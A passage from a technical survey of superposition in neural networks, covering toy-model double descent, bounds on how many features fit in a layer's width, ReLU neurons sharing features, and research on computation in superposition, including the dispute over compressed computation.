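With thousands of examples, the network learns features again. Five of them form a pentagon, and the network largely ignores the other 9,995. Henighan and colleagues tracked the change by calculating a dimensionality for each example, using its hidden vector in place of a feature direction. In small datasets of T examples, each example's dimensionality is 2/T, as expected for a regular polygon. In the largest datasets, the examples have small dimensionalities and five features have large ones. Between about 700 and 5,000 examples, neither the features nor the examples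 form a clear pattern.

In this middle range, the error on new data rises before it falls, a pattern researchers call double descent. This is surprising because more data should make it harder for a network to fit accidental details of its training set. Henighan and colleagues saw the same rise in error with more hidden dimensions, and a larger network sometimes did worse than a smaller one. As in earlier work on double descent, longer training made the rise larger, and strong weight decay removed it.

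The bump is small in their two-dimensional networks. Every input has a squared length of 1, so a network that outputs only zeros has a loss of 1, and theirs reached about 1.01. Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher who repeated the experiment, found the same three stages but losses as high as 5,000. The middle range in Jermyn's networks also ran from about 100 to 20,000 examples. Neither Jermyn nor the original team could explain the differences. Marius Hobbhahn also found double descent, with a tenth as many features and other loss functions, so the effect seems robust, though its size and position vary between experiments.

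Jermyn then tested what determines when networks start to learn features. The transition depended on how often features are active but not on the weight decay, which counts against the idea that it happens when weight decay penalizes storing more examples too heavily. Networks began to learn features once each feature had appeared about ten times in the training set, which takes about 10,000 examples when features are active with probability p = 0.001. The rule was less exact in networks with more hidden dimensions.

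A network can also store both features and individual training examples. When Jermyn repeated one example five times in a set of 30,000, it took the place of one of the five features in the pentagon. With more than five repeated examples, the network stored five of them and none of the features. In a set of T examples with n features, each active with probability p, learning a feature helps on the roughly Tp examples that contain it. Memorising an example that appears R times helps with about np active features each time, or Rnp in total. These rough estimates suggest that memorising is worthwhile when R exceeds about T/n, however sparse the features are. For larger datasets, the experiments fitted this rule with a threshold of about 0.4 T/n.

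Stored examples are easier to study than features in one respect, because researchers know a real network's training examples even when they don't know its features. Olah calculated a version of example dimensionality for a small handwritten-digit recognition network with 512 hidden neurons. Most digits had similar values, but a few had values almost 100 times higher, and these tended to be strangely drawn. The network may have memorised them as special cases, though Olah called the evidence far from conclusive.

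## How many features fit in a given width

A two-dimensional layer stored five features in one experiment and larger numbers of training examples in another, so width alone doesn't determine how much a layer can hold. Estimates of capacity also differ in whether they measure the number of nearly orthogonal directions available, the number of features a readout can recover, or the number of features a network represents after training. These numbers can differ by many orders of magnitude.

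### Nearly orthogonal directions

Random vectors show that a large layer has room for a huge number of nearly orthogonal directions. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, consider n vectors whose m coordinates are each 1/√m or −1/√m at random. Every vector has length 1, and the dot product of two of them is an average of m random signs. The probability that it exceeds a limit μ in size is at most 2e^(−mμ²/2). With n(n − 1)/2 pairs of vectors, the probability that any pair exceeds the limit is below n²e^(−mμ²/2). If this is at most 1, some choice of signs keeps every overlap within μ. A layer therefore has room for at least

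n = e^(mμ²/4)

such directions. If we allow overlaps up to 0.1, this gives 72 billion directions in 10,000 dimensions, and doubling the number of dimensions squares the number of directions.

The formula guarantees about 28,000 directions in a layer with 4,096 dimensions but only 12 in a layer with 1,000, even though 1,000 dimensions can hold 1,000 exactly orthogonal directions. The exponential growth becomes useful only when m is large compared with 1/μ². The formula gives a lower limit, since a careful arrangement may fit more directions than a random one.

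### The Welch bound

The Welch bound limits how small the overlaps can be on average. Suppose n directions of length 1 share m dimensions. The diagonal entries of the overlap matrix W^T W are all 1, so its eigenvalues add up to n, and at most m of them are nonzero. The squared entries of the matrix add up to the same total as the squared eigenvalues. This total is smallest when the m eigenvalues are all n/m, which gives n²/m. Subtracting the n diagonal entries leaves n²/m − n for the overlaps, and dividing by the n(n − 1) off-diagonal entries gives

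average squared overlap ≥ (n − m) / (m(n − 1))

The largest overlap must be at least the square root of this bound in size. For the three colours from the first section, the bound is 1/4, and they reach it because every overlap is −1/2, which squares to 1/4. The pentagon's average squared overlap also equals its bound, 0.375, but non-neighbours overlap more than average and neighbours less.

For 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, the bound is 0.0009, which corresponds to a typical overlap of 0.030. Random directions have a typical overlap of 0.032, so even a perfect arrangement would barely improve on them. With a million features, the bound rises only to 0.0010, or a typical overlap of 0.0316. Once features greatly outnumber dimensions, adding more hardly changes the average overlap. Interference depends much more on how many features are active. If k features are active at value 1 and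 their directions are random, the interference on each output has a variance of about k/m. With ten active features in 1,000 dimensions, the typical size of the interference is 0.1.

Closeness to the Welch bound is therefore weak evidence that training has arranged features efficiently. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) makes this point with a version of the bound that covers any linear readout. If the readout for feature i must return 1 when only that feature is active, with value 1, then its squared responses to the other features add up to at least 1/h_i − 1, where h_i is the leverage score from the section on shapes. The leverage scores add up to m, so the minimum total over all features is smallest when every score is m/n, which gives n²/m − n again. Any excess over the bound measures how unevenly the features share the layer.

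Random matrices with between 4.5 and 85 times as many directions as dimensions exceeded this bound by at most 0.05%. A useless arrangement can also reach the bound exactly. If features 1 to m each have their own dimension and features m + 1 to 2m reuse the same directions, every leverage score is 1/2, but no readout can identify which of two features with the same direction is active.

Borobia and colleagues also measured 40 published matrices. Of these, 24 came from sparse autoencoders, which are wide networks trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few learned directions. The other 16 came from the feedforward layers of a language model. All 40 exceeded the bound by 0.6% to 20%, in each case more than a random matrix of the same shape did. Fitting an autoencoder doesn't seem to cause this by itself. Autoencoders trained on a randomly initialised copy of one small language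 model exceeded the bound by only about 0.4–0.7%, less than those trained on the real model in all ten layers compared. The uneven sharing seems to reflect something the model learned, though this comparison covers only one pair of models.

### Why a low linear score can mislead

Nearly orthogonal directions are useful only if a readout can recover the features from their sum. For an antipodal pair of rare, independent features, a ReLU readout reaches an R² close to 1, while the best linear readout reaches only 1/2.

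The limit of 1/2 is a special case of a more general limit, which follows from a bound given by Shi and colleagues. If n independent features have equal variance, any linear readout from m dimensions leaves unexplained at least as much variance as n − m features have. The average R² is therefore at most m/n, however rare the features are. For 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, it can't exceed 0.1.

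The same layer can still identify active features very reliably. Suppose ten of the 10,000 features, chosen at random, are active at value 1. The interference on each output is then typically about 0.1, well below the active value of 1. R² is nevertheless low because a feature that is active once in a thousand inputs has a variance of about 0.001, while the squared interference averages about 0.01, ten times as much. A linear readout can reduce the error by shrinking all its outputs, but this also weakens the reading of the feature itself.

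A readout can instead apply a threshold at 0.5. An active feature reads about 1 and an inactive one about 0, so interference has to reach five times its typical size to cause a mistake. If interference follows a bell curve, this happens to a given output about three times in ten million, and the readout gets all 10,000 features right on about 99.7% of inputs. A linear readout's errors are each small compared with the gap between 0 and 1, but they occur on every input, so they add up to far more than the variance of a rare feature.

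Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove a result of this kind for the toy model's own readout, ReLU(W^T h + b). They assume that features are 0 or 1 and active independently with the same probability, and that the directions are evenly spread with small overlaps. The bias subtracts the average interference plus 1/2, which puts the threshold halfway between the two feature values. With high probability, the readout then identifies exactly which features are active, as long as the average number active is well below m/log n. (All logarithms here are natural.) The constants in the proof are conservative. For 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions and a 99% success rate, the theorem guarantees exact identification only when fewer than four features are active on average, even if every overlap is as small as the Welch bound allows.

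Restricting features to 0 and 1 also makes the task easier, because interference of size 0.1 would often hide a feature active at 0.05.

### Random sets and worst cases

A readout that works for almost every set of active features can still fail for some. In the example with 10,000 random directions, a typical inactive feature has an average overlap of about 0.107 with the ten features that overlap most positively with it. If exactly those ten are active, its readout is 1.07 and it looks fully active. A random choice of ten features is extremely unlikely to produce this set, but real features don't occur in random combinations.

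Ivanitskiy and colleagues also calculate how many features can be active at once with the toy model's readout still correct for every combination. One of their examples has 50 features in 25 dimensions, with every overlap equal to 1/7 or −1/7. With three active features, an active feature reads at least 1 − 2/7 = 5/7 and an inactive one reads at most 3/7, so a threshold between 3/7 and 5/7 always works. With four, both limits become 4/7, and no threshold works for every combination. But they show an input with six active features that the same weights handle correctly.

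For arrangements like this, where all overlaps have the same size and n exceeds m + 1, the guaranteed number of active features is about half of √(m(n − 1)/(n − m)). When features greatly outnumber dimensions, this is about √m/2. Random directions have a slightly lower guarantee, of order √(m/log n). In 10,000 dimensions, the guarantee therefore covers at most a few dozen active features, although the readout can handle hundreds in most random combinations.

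### Recovery by sparse optimisation

A more elaborate readout can avoid most of this loss. Compressed sensing, a field that reconstructs signals from few measurements, uses the fact that only k of the n features are active. Many lists of feature values could produce the same hidden vector h, and a method called basis pursuit picks the one whose absolute values have the smallest sum.

In the colour example, a dark red and a salmon pink land on the same point. The dark red's values add up to 1/3 and the salmon pink's to 7/3. Basis pursuit returns the candidate with the smallest sum, so it returns the dark red, which is correct if only one colour is present.

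For suitable feature directions, this recovers every combination of k features exactly when the width is of order

k log(n/k)

The features can take any values, positive or negative, and random directions work with high probability. The basic result assumes that h has no noise. Recovering the features also requires solving an optimisation problem for each input, which a single layer of a neural network can't do.

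A counting argument explains why the width has this form. With unlimited precision, one dimension could store any number of features that are 0 or 1. If their weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the features become the binary digits of a single number. Real networks have limited precision. Shi and colleagues note that if each coordinate lies between −R and R, and values must be at least δ apart to count as different, the layer has at most (1 + 2R/δ)^m distinguishable states. There are at least (n/k)^k ways to choose k active features out of n. Giving each choice its own state requires

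m ≥ k log(n/k) / log(1 + 2R/δ)

No readout, however clever, can do better than this at a fixed precision.

### One linear map for every combination

Garg and colleagues ask how wide the network must be for the next layer to recover the features with a single linear map. They separate two parts of the linear representation hypothesis. Linear representation means that h is a sum of feature directions, and linear accessibility means that a dot product with h recovers each feature. The toy model's antipodal pair is linearly represented but not linearly accessible.

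Their readout has its own weights V, so it need not reuse the feature directions. It must recover every feature to within an error ε, for every input with at most k active features and values between −1 and 1. They prove that a width of order k² log n is enough, and that the network needs a width of at least order

(k²/log k) log(n/k)

Both hold for a fixed ε, and the second also requires n > 5k³/ε². The required width therefore grows almost as the square of the number of active features, whereas sparse optimisation needs a width roughly proportional to that number.

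The proof that k² log n dimensions are enough uses the random directions from earlier. If every overlap is below ε/k, then k active features together add less than ε to any output. Setting μ = ε/k in the packing formula gives a sufficient width of 4k² log n/ε². With a billion features, ten of them active, and errors below 1/2, this comes to about 33,000 dimensions. With 10,000 features it comes to about 14,700, which is no use because giving each feature its own dimension would take only 10,000.

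The proof of the lower limit uses the matrix V^T W, whose entries measure how strongly each readout responds to each feature. Its diagonal entries must be close to 1, but its rank is at most m. An earlier theorem by Noga Alon shows that such a matrix must contain a large off-diagonal entry if m is too small. The theorem applies to every sufficiently large subset of the features, so large entries must be common. A counting argument then shows that, for at least one readout, at least 2k features each contribute more than ε/k. At least k of these contributions have the same sign, and activating those k features together produces an error above ε.

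Garg and colleagues extend the lower limit to features that are either 0 or 1, where the readout only has to determine whether each feature is active. Adding a bias and an increasing activation function, such as a ReLU, doesn't change the limit, because they only move a threshold along the same linear reading. The limit is compatible with Ivanitskiy and colleagues' readout, which handles m/log n active features, because their result allows failures on rare combinations, while Garg and colleagues allow none.

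| Readout | Feature values | Combinations it must handle | Width needed, ignoring constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, error below ε | −1 to 1 | every set of k | between (k²/log k) log(n/k) and k² log n |
| Linear with a threshold | 0 or 1 | every set of k | the same |
| Linear with a threshold | 0 or 1 | almost all random sets of about k | k log n is enough |
| Sparse optimisation | any | every set of k | k log(n/k) is enough |

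The lower limit concerns how readouts overlap with feature directions, which may differ from how the directions overlap with each other. Suppose we add one long vector to every feature direction and a different long vector, nearly orthogonal to the first, to every readout. All the feature directions then point almost the same way, but the readouts barely respond to the vector added to the directions, so the features remain recoverable. Garg and colleagues prove that this can't happen if all the vectors have lengths close to 1. In a trained network without this constraint on length, high similarity between two feature directions doesn't show that they will interfere with each other in the next layer.

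### When "exponentially many" misleads

All these results allow the number of features to grow exponentially with width, as long as the number active at once stays fixed. That condition is plausible if new features represent increasingly fine distinctions. A network that learns to tell a hundred dog breeds apart gains many features, but a photograph of one dog still activates only a few of them.

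The situation is different if each new feature is as common as the old ones. If every feature is active with probability p, then k = pn, and sparse optimisation needs a width of order np log(1/p). The number of features per dimension is then about

1 / (p log(1/p))

up to a constant, and this doesn't grow with the width. It is about 22 when p = 0.01 and about 145 when p = 0.001. The layer still holds more features than dimensions, but the number grows only in proportion to the width.

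A single linear map that has to work for every combination of features does much worse. A width of k² log n is sufficient for it, which becomes p²n² log n when k = pn. At p = 0.001, this exceeds n once there are more than about 88,000 features, even ignoring the constant factor. Beyond that point, giving each feature its own dimension would take less width.

The next layer may also be unable to use so many features. As Garg and colleagues point out, a layer can compute only as many linear functions of the previous layer as it has neurons. It therefore can't read out exponentially many features separately. Computing new features from stored ones also requires extra width, as the next section explains.

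### Capacity as a budget

Training minimises a loss, so a network may represent fewer features than a suitable readout could recover. Scherlis and colleagues treat the choice of which features to represent as a problem of dividing m dimensions among them. Each feature gets between 0 and 1 dimension, and the shares add up to at most m. They prove that for every such division that uses all m dimensions, some set of feature directions achieves it.

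At the optimum, all features with partial shares have the same marginal benefit, so a little more capacity for any of them would reduce the loss by the same amount. Giving that capacity to a dropped feature would reduce the loss by less, and taking it from a feature with its own dimension would increase the loss by more.

In their network, which predicts a weighted sum of squared features, the shares have an exact formula. For features with kurtosis κ above 3 and coefficients v_i, the share of feature i is

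C_i = ((κ − 1) v_i/λ − 2) / (κ − 3)

with negative results replaced by 0 and results above 1 replaced by 1. The number λ acts as a price for capacity, and it must be set so that the shares add up to m. The network drops features with v_i below 2λ/(κ − 1) and gives a whole dimension to those with v_i above λ.

Suppose four features compete for two dimensions. As before, they are independent and spread evenly around zero when active, so κ = 1.8/p.

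| Coefficient v | Share at p = 0.1 | Share at p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.04 |

When features are active 10% of the time, the network gives the first its own dimension, has the next two share the other, and drops the fourth. When they are active 1% of the time, interference matters less, so the network also represents the fourth, leaving slightly less capacity for the other three. If the features were active more than 60% of the time, the best solution would represent only two of them.

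The single large group in Scherlis and colleagues' network can divide capacity among features in any proportion. The network built by Elhage and colleagues can't always do this, because each of its small groups, such as an antipodal pair or a triangle, takes up a whole number of dimensions when the layer is fully used. The advantage of small groups is that the network can change the length of the vectors in one group without affecting any feature's share in the others.

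A feature's share of capacity describes only the lengths and overlaps of the directions, not how well a readout recovers the feature.

### Large networks with equal features

A network with thousands of equally frequent and equally important features can be described by statistics instead of the geometry of individual directions. Cowsik, Dolev and Infanger (2024), in *The Persian Rug*, trained versions of the toy model with up to 8,192 features and separate weights for the readout. In the largest networks, every output had nearly the same bias, response to its own feature and total interference. Even with 512 features, each active 4.5% of the time, the responses were all about 1.29 and the biases about −0.18, varying by only about 0.01.

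Each output receives interference through many small weights, so the total interference follows a bell curve. The loss then depends on only three numbers: an output's response to its own feature, the bias, and the typical size of the interference. Training can set the first two freely, but a limit much like the Welch bound applies to the third.

To test this description, Cowsik and colleagues designed weights by hand that reach the limit, then optimised the other two numbers. The resulting loss matched that of trained networks. The hand-designed weights form a fractal pattern that resembles a Persian rug, while trained weights look random, so the detailed pattern evidently makes no difference to the loss.

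Cowsik and colleagues also argue that when features are very sparse, no other function applied to each output separately can improve on the ReLU by more than a constant factor. Each output receives only the sum of its own feature and the interference, so such a function can't separate the two. A readout that compares several outputs, such as basis pursuit, isn't subject to this limit.

### When networks drop some of their features

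This description assumes that the network represents every feature. *Emergent phases of superposition* shows that it does so only above a critical width. The main experiment had 10,000 equally important features, with 50 active on average and values spread evenly between 0 and 2. In narrow networks, the features split into two groups, one with direction lengths around 1 and the other with lengths near zero, even though nothing in the data distinguished them. As the width increased, more features joined the first group until it contained all of them.

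The network used superposition at every width tested, representing more features than it had dimensions. It represented the most features per dimension near the critical width. Beyond that width, there were no more features to add, and extra dimensions only reduced interference.

To predict the number of represented features, the paper compares the cost of dropping a feature with the cost of representing it. Dropping costs the same at any width. Representing a feature exposes it to interference, which falls as the layer gets wider. The two costs become comparable at a width of order

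k log(n/k)

where k is now the average number of active features. Experiments with different values of k confirmed this scaling.

The loss behaves differently on the two sides. Let v̄ and σ² be the mean and variance of a feature's value when it is active, and let L be the squared error averaged over all n features. Far below the critical width,

L ≈ (k/n)(v̄² + σ²)

This is roughly what a network would get by outputting zero for everything, because it represents too few features to make much difference. Far above the critical width, but with features still greatly outnumbering dimensions,

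L ≈ (2σ²k²/(mn)) log(n/k)

A rough argument gives the same formula. The k active features cause interference with a variance of about k(v̄² + σ²)/m on every output. To keep false readings from swamping the roughly k correct ones, the bias must subtract about √(2 log(n/k)) times the typical size of the interference. This weakens every active feature by the same amount. Longer feature directions can compensate for the average loss, but not for features that are stronger or weaker than average, so a fraction σ²/(v̄² + σ²) of the squared loss remains. Multiplying the square of the subtracted amount by this fraction gives 2σ²k log(n/k)/m for each active feature, and multiplying by k/n gives the average over all features.

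Below the critical width, the loss is proportional to the number of active features and depends only weakly on the width. Above it, doubling the number of active features roughly quadruples the loss, and doubling the width halves it. In the main experiment, the first formula gives a loss of 0.0067 and the second gives 0.88/m, or about 0.0009 at 1,000 dimensions. The two are equal at about 130 dimensions, which is only a rough estimate of the critical width because neither formula is accurate near it.

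The critical width has the same form as the width for sparse optimisation, although the toy model uses only one linear map and a ReLU. This doesn't contradict Garg and colleagues' near-quadratic limit, because the toy model minimises its average error on random combinations of features, and its error on rare combinations can be large. It also begins to represent a feature as soon as doing so lowers the loss at all. Near the critical width, the error on a represented feature is still comparable to the error from dropping it, so a network can represent all its features without recovering any of them accurately.

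### Unequal frequencies and other objectives

*Emergent phases of superposition* also varied how often each feature is active. Feature i was active with a probability proportional to i^(−α), a power law, and the average number of active features stayed at ten. With α = 0.2 and 10,000 features, the most common feature is active about six times as often as the rarest.

Making feature frequencies more unequal raised the critical width but lowered the loss. The critical width rises because the rarest features are the last ones worth representing. Dropping a feature that is almost never active adds very little to the loss, while representing it still exposes it to interference from common features.

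The loss falls because the network gives common features a larger share of the dimensions. These features then receive less interference, so a less negative bias and shorter vectors are enough to compensate for it. Rare features receive more interference, but errors on them matter less often. The simplest version of the theory treats all represented features alike, so it misses this improvement. A correction for small differences in frequency predicts that the loss falls, but the paper doesn't cover very unequal frequencies, and it treats correlated features only in a simple symmetric form.

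The training objective can matter even more than the frequencies. Borobia and colleagues trained 400 small networks on one family of tasks, some with squared error and others with the fourth power of the error. They then calculated how many features can be active at once while each feature still has a linear threshold rule that detects it correctly in every combination. With squared error, the limit was one active feature, and the interference under the best linear readout was 19 to 32 times the Welch bound. An excess that large means some features had almost no share of the layer. With the fourth power, the interference was within 0.02% of the bound, and the limit rose with width to about ten active features at 400 dimensions. This fits Linda's finding in linear networks that the fourth power spreads features out while squared error does not.

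## When the bottleneck is made of neurons

The capacity results above mostly describe a hidden layer with no special axes. Rotating such a layer changes what each coordinate responds to but not the network's output, so the individual coordinates have no particular meaning.

Many layers in real networks consist of neurons, so Elhage and colleagues also trained a version with a ReLU on the hidden layer:

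h = ReLU(Wx)

x' = ReLU(W^T h + b)

The new ReLU acts on each coordinate separately, which gives the layer a privileged basis. Each row of W now shows how strongly each feature drives one neuron, so researchers can read W directly instead of relying on the overlap matrix.

### Features as sets of neurons

The hidden ReLU rules out the simplest way for two features to share a dimension, the antipodal pair. With W = (1, −1), the second feature gives the neuron a negative input. The ReLU turns this into zero, so the feature's value never reaches the readout.

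Features can still share neurons if each feature has a different set of them. Five neurons form ten different pairs, so ten features can each have a pair. Suppose each feature has a weight of 0.71 (1/√2) to its own two neurons and −0.71 to the other three, with no biases. If one feature is active with value x, only its own two neurons fire, each at 0.71x. The feature's output is then 0.5x + 0.5x = x. For a feature that shares one of the two neurons, the output is 0.5x − 0.5x = 0. For a feature that shares neither, the sum is −x, which the output ReLU removes. Five neurons can therefore recover any one of ten features exactly.

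However, when two features are active at once, the network can lose both. If one feature uses neurons 1 and 2, another uses neurons 3 and 4, and both have value 1, the positive and negative weights cancel in all four neurons. The fifth neuron receives only negative input, so the whole hidden layer is zero. As with the pentagon, the arrangement helps only when features are sparse.

Elhage and colleagues used the same ten features and five neurons, with importance 0.75^i. Because such small networks were hard to train well, the researchers trained 1,000 at each level of sparsity and kept the one with the lowest loss. As the features became sparser, the neurons went from monosemantic to polysemantic, at first representing a few features each and then more. At some levels, the same network contained both kinds of neuron. Features typically corresponded to sets of neurons, and the best network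 kept the same arrangement over ranges of sparsity. This looks like a phase change at the level of neurons, though Elhage and colleagues weren't sure how to define it precisely or how much would carry over to real models.

*Toy Models of Superposition* also points out a serious weakness of this model. The task is only to copy the input, so the hidden ReLU doesn't help and restricts how the network can store features. Training therefore produces weights and biases that bypass it whenever possible. If the hidden neurons have biases, these become positive. With a bias of 2, a neuron that would receive −0.8 receives 1.2, so the ReLU leaves it unchanged, and the output biases can subtract the surplus. The layer then behaves linearly, and arrangements like the pentagon work again. Without hidden biases, a network with enough features can imitate a bias by averaging over many of them.

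### Computing absolute values

To make the hidden ReLU useful, Elhage and colleagues changed the task. Active features now take values between −1 and 1, the network has to output the absolute value of each, and its two layers have separate weights:

h = ReLU(W_1 x)

y = ReLU(W_2 h + b)

Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), a feature needs two neurons, one that fires for positive values and one for negative values. A network with three features and six neurons learned exactly this solution.

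In the main experiment, a network computed the absolute values of 100 features, with feature i given importance 0.8^i. It had 40 neurons, enough for 20 features at two neurons each. When features were dense, each neuron represented a single feature, but when they were sparse enough, the network represented more features than it had neurons. The network needs its hidden neurons' ReLUs to compute an absolute value, so neurons shared between features can both store and compute, at least approximately.

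At intermediate levels of sparsity, many neurons were monosemantic, especially those for the most important features, while a few were highly polysemantic. Many others had a large weight on one primary feature and small weights on one or more secondary features. Nearly all the inputs that activate such a neuron most strongly would contain its primary feature, so someone who looked only at those inputs would think the neuron was monosemantic.

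### One neuron cancels another's error

Elhage and colleagues examined the weights of a network that used only a little superposition. Most of its neurons computed absolute values as expected, but two pairs followed a different pattern.

Suppose one neuron responds to positive values of feature 1 and negative values of feature 2. With equal weights, it computes ReLU(x_1 − x_2) and passes the result to both outputs. When only one feature is active, and has the sign the neuron responds to, the other feature's output should be zero but instead equals the active feature's magnitude.

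The trained network instead used unequal weights, as in this example from the paper. The shared neuron computes

u = ReLU(2x_1 − x_2/2)

and contributes u/2 to output 1 and 2u to output 2. Each feature still reaches its own output at the right strength, since 2 × 1/2 = 1 and 1/2 × 2 = 1. But feature 1 at value 1 now causes a false reading of 4 in output 2, while feature 2 at −1 causes one of only 0.25 in output 1. Nearly all the interference runs in one direction, so one further connection can deal with it. A second neuron, which fires when feature 1 is positive, has a strong negative weight to output 2.

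The table shows the result if this second neuron computes ReLU(x_1) and its weight to output 2 is −4. We chose these values for simplicity. Separate neurons handle negative values of feature 1 and positive values of feature 2, and the biases are zero.

| x_1 | x_2 | Correct outputs | Output 1 | Output 2 without inhibition | Output 2 with inhibition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 and 0 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
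| 0 | −1 | 0 and 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 and 1 | 1.25 | 5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 and 1 | 0.75 | 4 | 0 |

The large false reading in the first row disappears. In the last row, the network misses feature 2, but this happens only when both features are active. A weight more negative than −4 would also work when feature 1 is active alone, because the output ReLU turns any negative total into zero. The pattern replaces a large positive error, which could greatly increase the loss, with a negative error of limited size. It doesn't save a neuron on its own, since two separate neurons could handle the same two cases without error. The network benefits only if the inhibiting neuron is also used for something else.

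### Computing every pair

*Compressed Computation* (2025), a study of trained networks that compute logical ANDs, raises a problem with experiments like this one. When a hidden layer is smaller than the input, as with 40 neurons for 100 features, it is hard to tell whether the network computes in superposition or has only compressed its input. A task with more outputs than inputs can distinguish between the two.

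*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) studies such a task. The input has n features, each 0 or 1, with at most k active, and the network must compute the AND of every pair. The obvious method gives each pair a neuron that computes ReLU(x_1 + x_2 − 1), which is 1 only if both features are active. With 1,000 features, this takes 499,500 neurons.

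The construction connects each neuron to a random subset of the features, with weights of 1 and a bias of −1, so a neuron fires when at least two features in its subset are active. To read off the AND of two features, one averages the activations of all the neurons connected to both.

For example, take 10,000 neurons, each connected to any given feature with probability 0.05. Two features then share about 10,000 × 0.05² = 25 neurons. If only those two features are active, all 25 neurons output 1, so their average is 1. If one of the two is active together with some third feature, only the neurons among the 25 that are also connected to the third feature fire. There are typically one or two of these, so the average is about 0.05 when it should be 0. Ten thousand neurons can thus compute half a million ANDs with typically small errors, provided few features are active.

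The formal result covers every pair and every allowed input. For a fixed k and a fixed error, the number of neurons has to grow only as a power of log n, but this factor is still large at realistic sizes. Shi and colleagues calculate that the factor in the proof, (log₂ n)⁸, is about 25 billion for a million features.

This version also gives the network each input feature separately. If the inputs are in superposition, the layer has to read them from overlapping directions, and the resulting errors enter every neuron. The required width then grows roughly as √n. Storing the same features, with a fixed number active at once, takes a width of only about log n.

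In deeper networks, each layer passes its small errors on to the next. Hänni and colleagues therefore place an error-correcting layer after each computing layer to push the stored values back towards 0 and 1. With these layers, a network of width m can imitate a sparse logical circuit of width about m^1.5, ignoring logarithmic factors, on all but a negligible fraction of inputs. They assume that features are sparse and either on or off, and acknowledge that both assumptions may be false for real networks.

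They also show that a layer with random weights and no training makes all pairwise ANDs readable, with errors of about 1/√m. To read one, we add up the activations of the neurons to which both features connect with the same sign, subtract those of the others and rescale. This works because neurons of the first kind fire more strongly on average when both features are active. An interpretability researcher can therefore find a combination of features in a layer's activations even if the network never learned it and no later layer uses it.

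### Why the weights limit computation

A network can store features in random directions, but to compute a particular function, its weights must specify that function. In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) use this to derive a lower bound on width.

Suppose we want one network design that can produce any ordered list of r different ANDs, depending only on how we set its weights. The same r ANDs can appear in r! orders, and each order requires different weights. Distinguishing r! cases takes about r log r bits. If the design has a fixed number of layers, each with m² weights of limited precision, it can hold only about m² bits. So m must be at least of order √(r log r), which means that m neurons can compute at most about

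m² / log m

new features. Adler and Shavit prove that the limit also holds if the network may give wrong answers on a fixed fraction of the relevant inputs, as long as this is below half. It applies to any activation function.

Ignoring constants, 10,000 neurons can compute about 11 million such features, far fewer than the 72 billion nearly orthogonal directions that fit in the same width (see the previous section). Doubling the width squares the number of directions but only about quadruples the number of computable features.

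Adler and Shavit also give a construction that comes close to the limit, using about √r log r neurons. It makes no errors, so one can chain any number of such computations without correction layers. It assumes that only a few features are active; allowing k active features multiplies the number of neurons by about k·2^k·log n. The method depends on how many outputs each input affects. If every input affects only a few, the network routes each input to a group of neurons for each of those outputs. These groups overlap, which keeps the width small. Adler and others later found signs of the same routing in small networks trained to compute ANDs.

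Hänni and colleagues' result doesn't contradict the lower limit, even though a power of log n is far less than the square root of the number of pairs. Their task always covers all pairs, so the weights don't have to specify which ones to compute. They also leave out the readout, which needs separate weights for every pair. According to Shi and colleagues, the difference in tasks matters more than whether the answers are exact, because rounding makes an approximate answer exact if its error is below 1/2. The quadratic limit therefore applies to designs that can be set to compute any list in a large family, while a network for one particular, regular task can need fewer neurons.

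### The dispute over compressed computation

These constructions show that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. In 2025, Braun and colleagues introduced a network that seemed to have learned such weights. It had 50 hidden neurons and was trained to compute ReLU(x_i) for 100 sparse features with values between −1 and 1.

A network without superposition could compute 50 of these 100 functions exactly and output zero for the rest. When a feature it ignores is active, the squared error averages 1/6, the mean of ReLU(x)². Since half the features are ignored, the average over all 100 is 1/12, or about 0.083, per active feature. The trained network did better when features were sparse, apparently by computing more functions than it had neurons.

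Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced this advantage to a side effect of the architecture. The network first placed the 100 features along random directions in 1,000 dimensions. A residual connection then added this input to the output of the neurons, and the training target was x + ReLU(x). Because the random directions overlap slightly, the residual connection delivered each feature together with small amounts of the others. The neurons therefore had to produce

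ReLU(x) + Mx

where the matrix M corrects for the overlaps. When Bhagat and colleagues set M to zero, the network no longer beat the simple solution on sparse inputs. A network trained with M lost its advantage as soon as they continued training without it. Making the entries of M larger improved the loss, up to a typical size of about 0.03.

This is good evidence that the advantage came from the mixing term and not from computing 100 ReLUs. It is not clear exactly how the network used the mixing. Bhagat and colleagues derived weights from M alone, and these followed the same general pattern as the trained weights but had a higher loss. Shi and colleagues add that the published curves come from single runs.

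Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed the residual connection and changed the loss. With squared error, the network again computed half of the functions and ignored the rest. With the fourth power of the error, it computed all 100 about equally well. Five exponents between 2.5 and 8 had this effect.

The network represents each feature with a set of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belongs to the sets of ten to twelve features. Weights from a feature to its own neurons are about 0.34, and the others are slightly negative. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved one feature's activation values onto another feature's neurons, the second feature always had the highest output. They then rebuilt the network from the sets alone, using one weight for neurons in a feature's set, one for all other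 neurons and one scale for the outputs. The loss rose by only 13%, whereas computing half the functions and ignoring the rest gives a loss 28 times that of the trained network. Sets designed by hand worked about as well, so the particular sets the network learned don't seem to matter much. The researchers couldn't fully explain the remaining gap, which comes from variation in the individual weights.

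The choice of loss probably matters so much because this network has no ReLU on its outputs. The 100 inputs in which a single feature has value 1 produce 100 hidden vectors in 50 dimensions, so the argument for the linear model applies, and the squared errors on these inputs add up to at least 100 − 50 = 50. Ignoring 50 features already reaches this minimum, so sharing neurons cannot lower the squared error on such inputs any further. Sharing can lower the fourth-power loss, as it did in Linda's linear networks and those of Borobia and colleagues. The absolute-value network has a ReLU on its outputs, and it shares neurons even with squared error.

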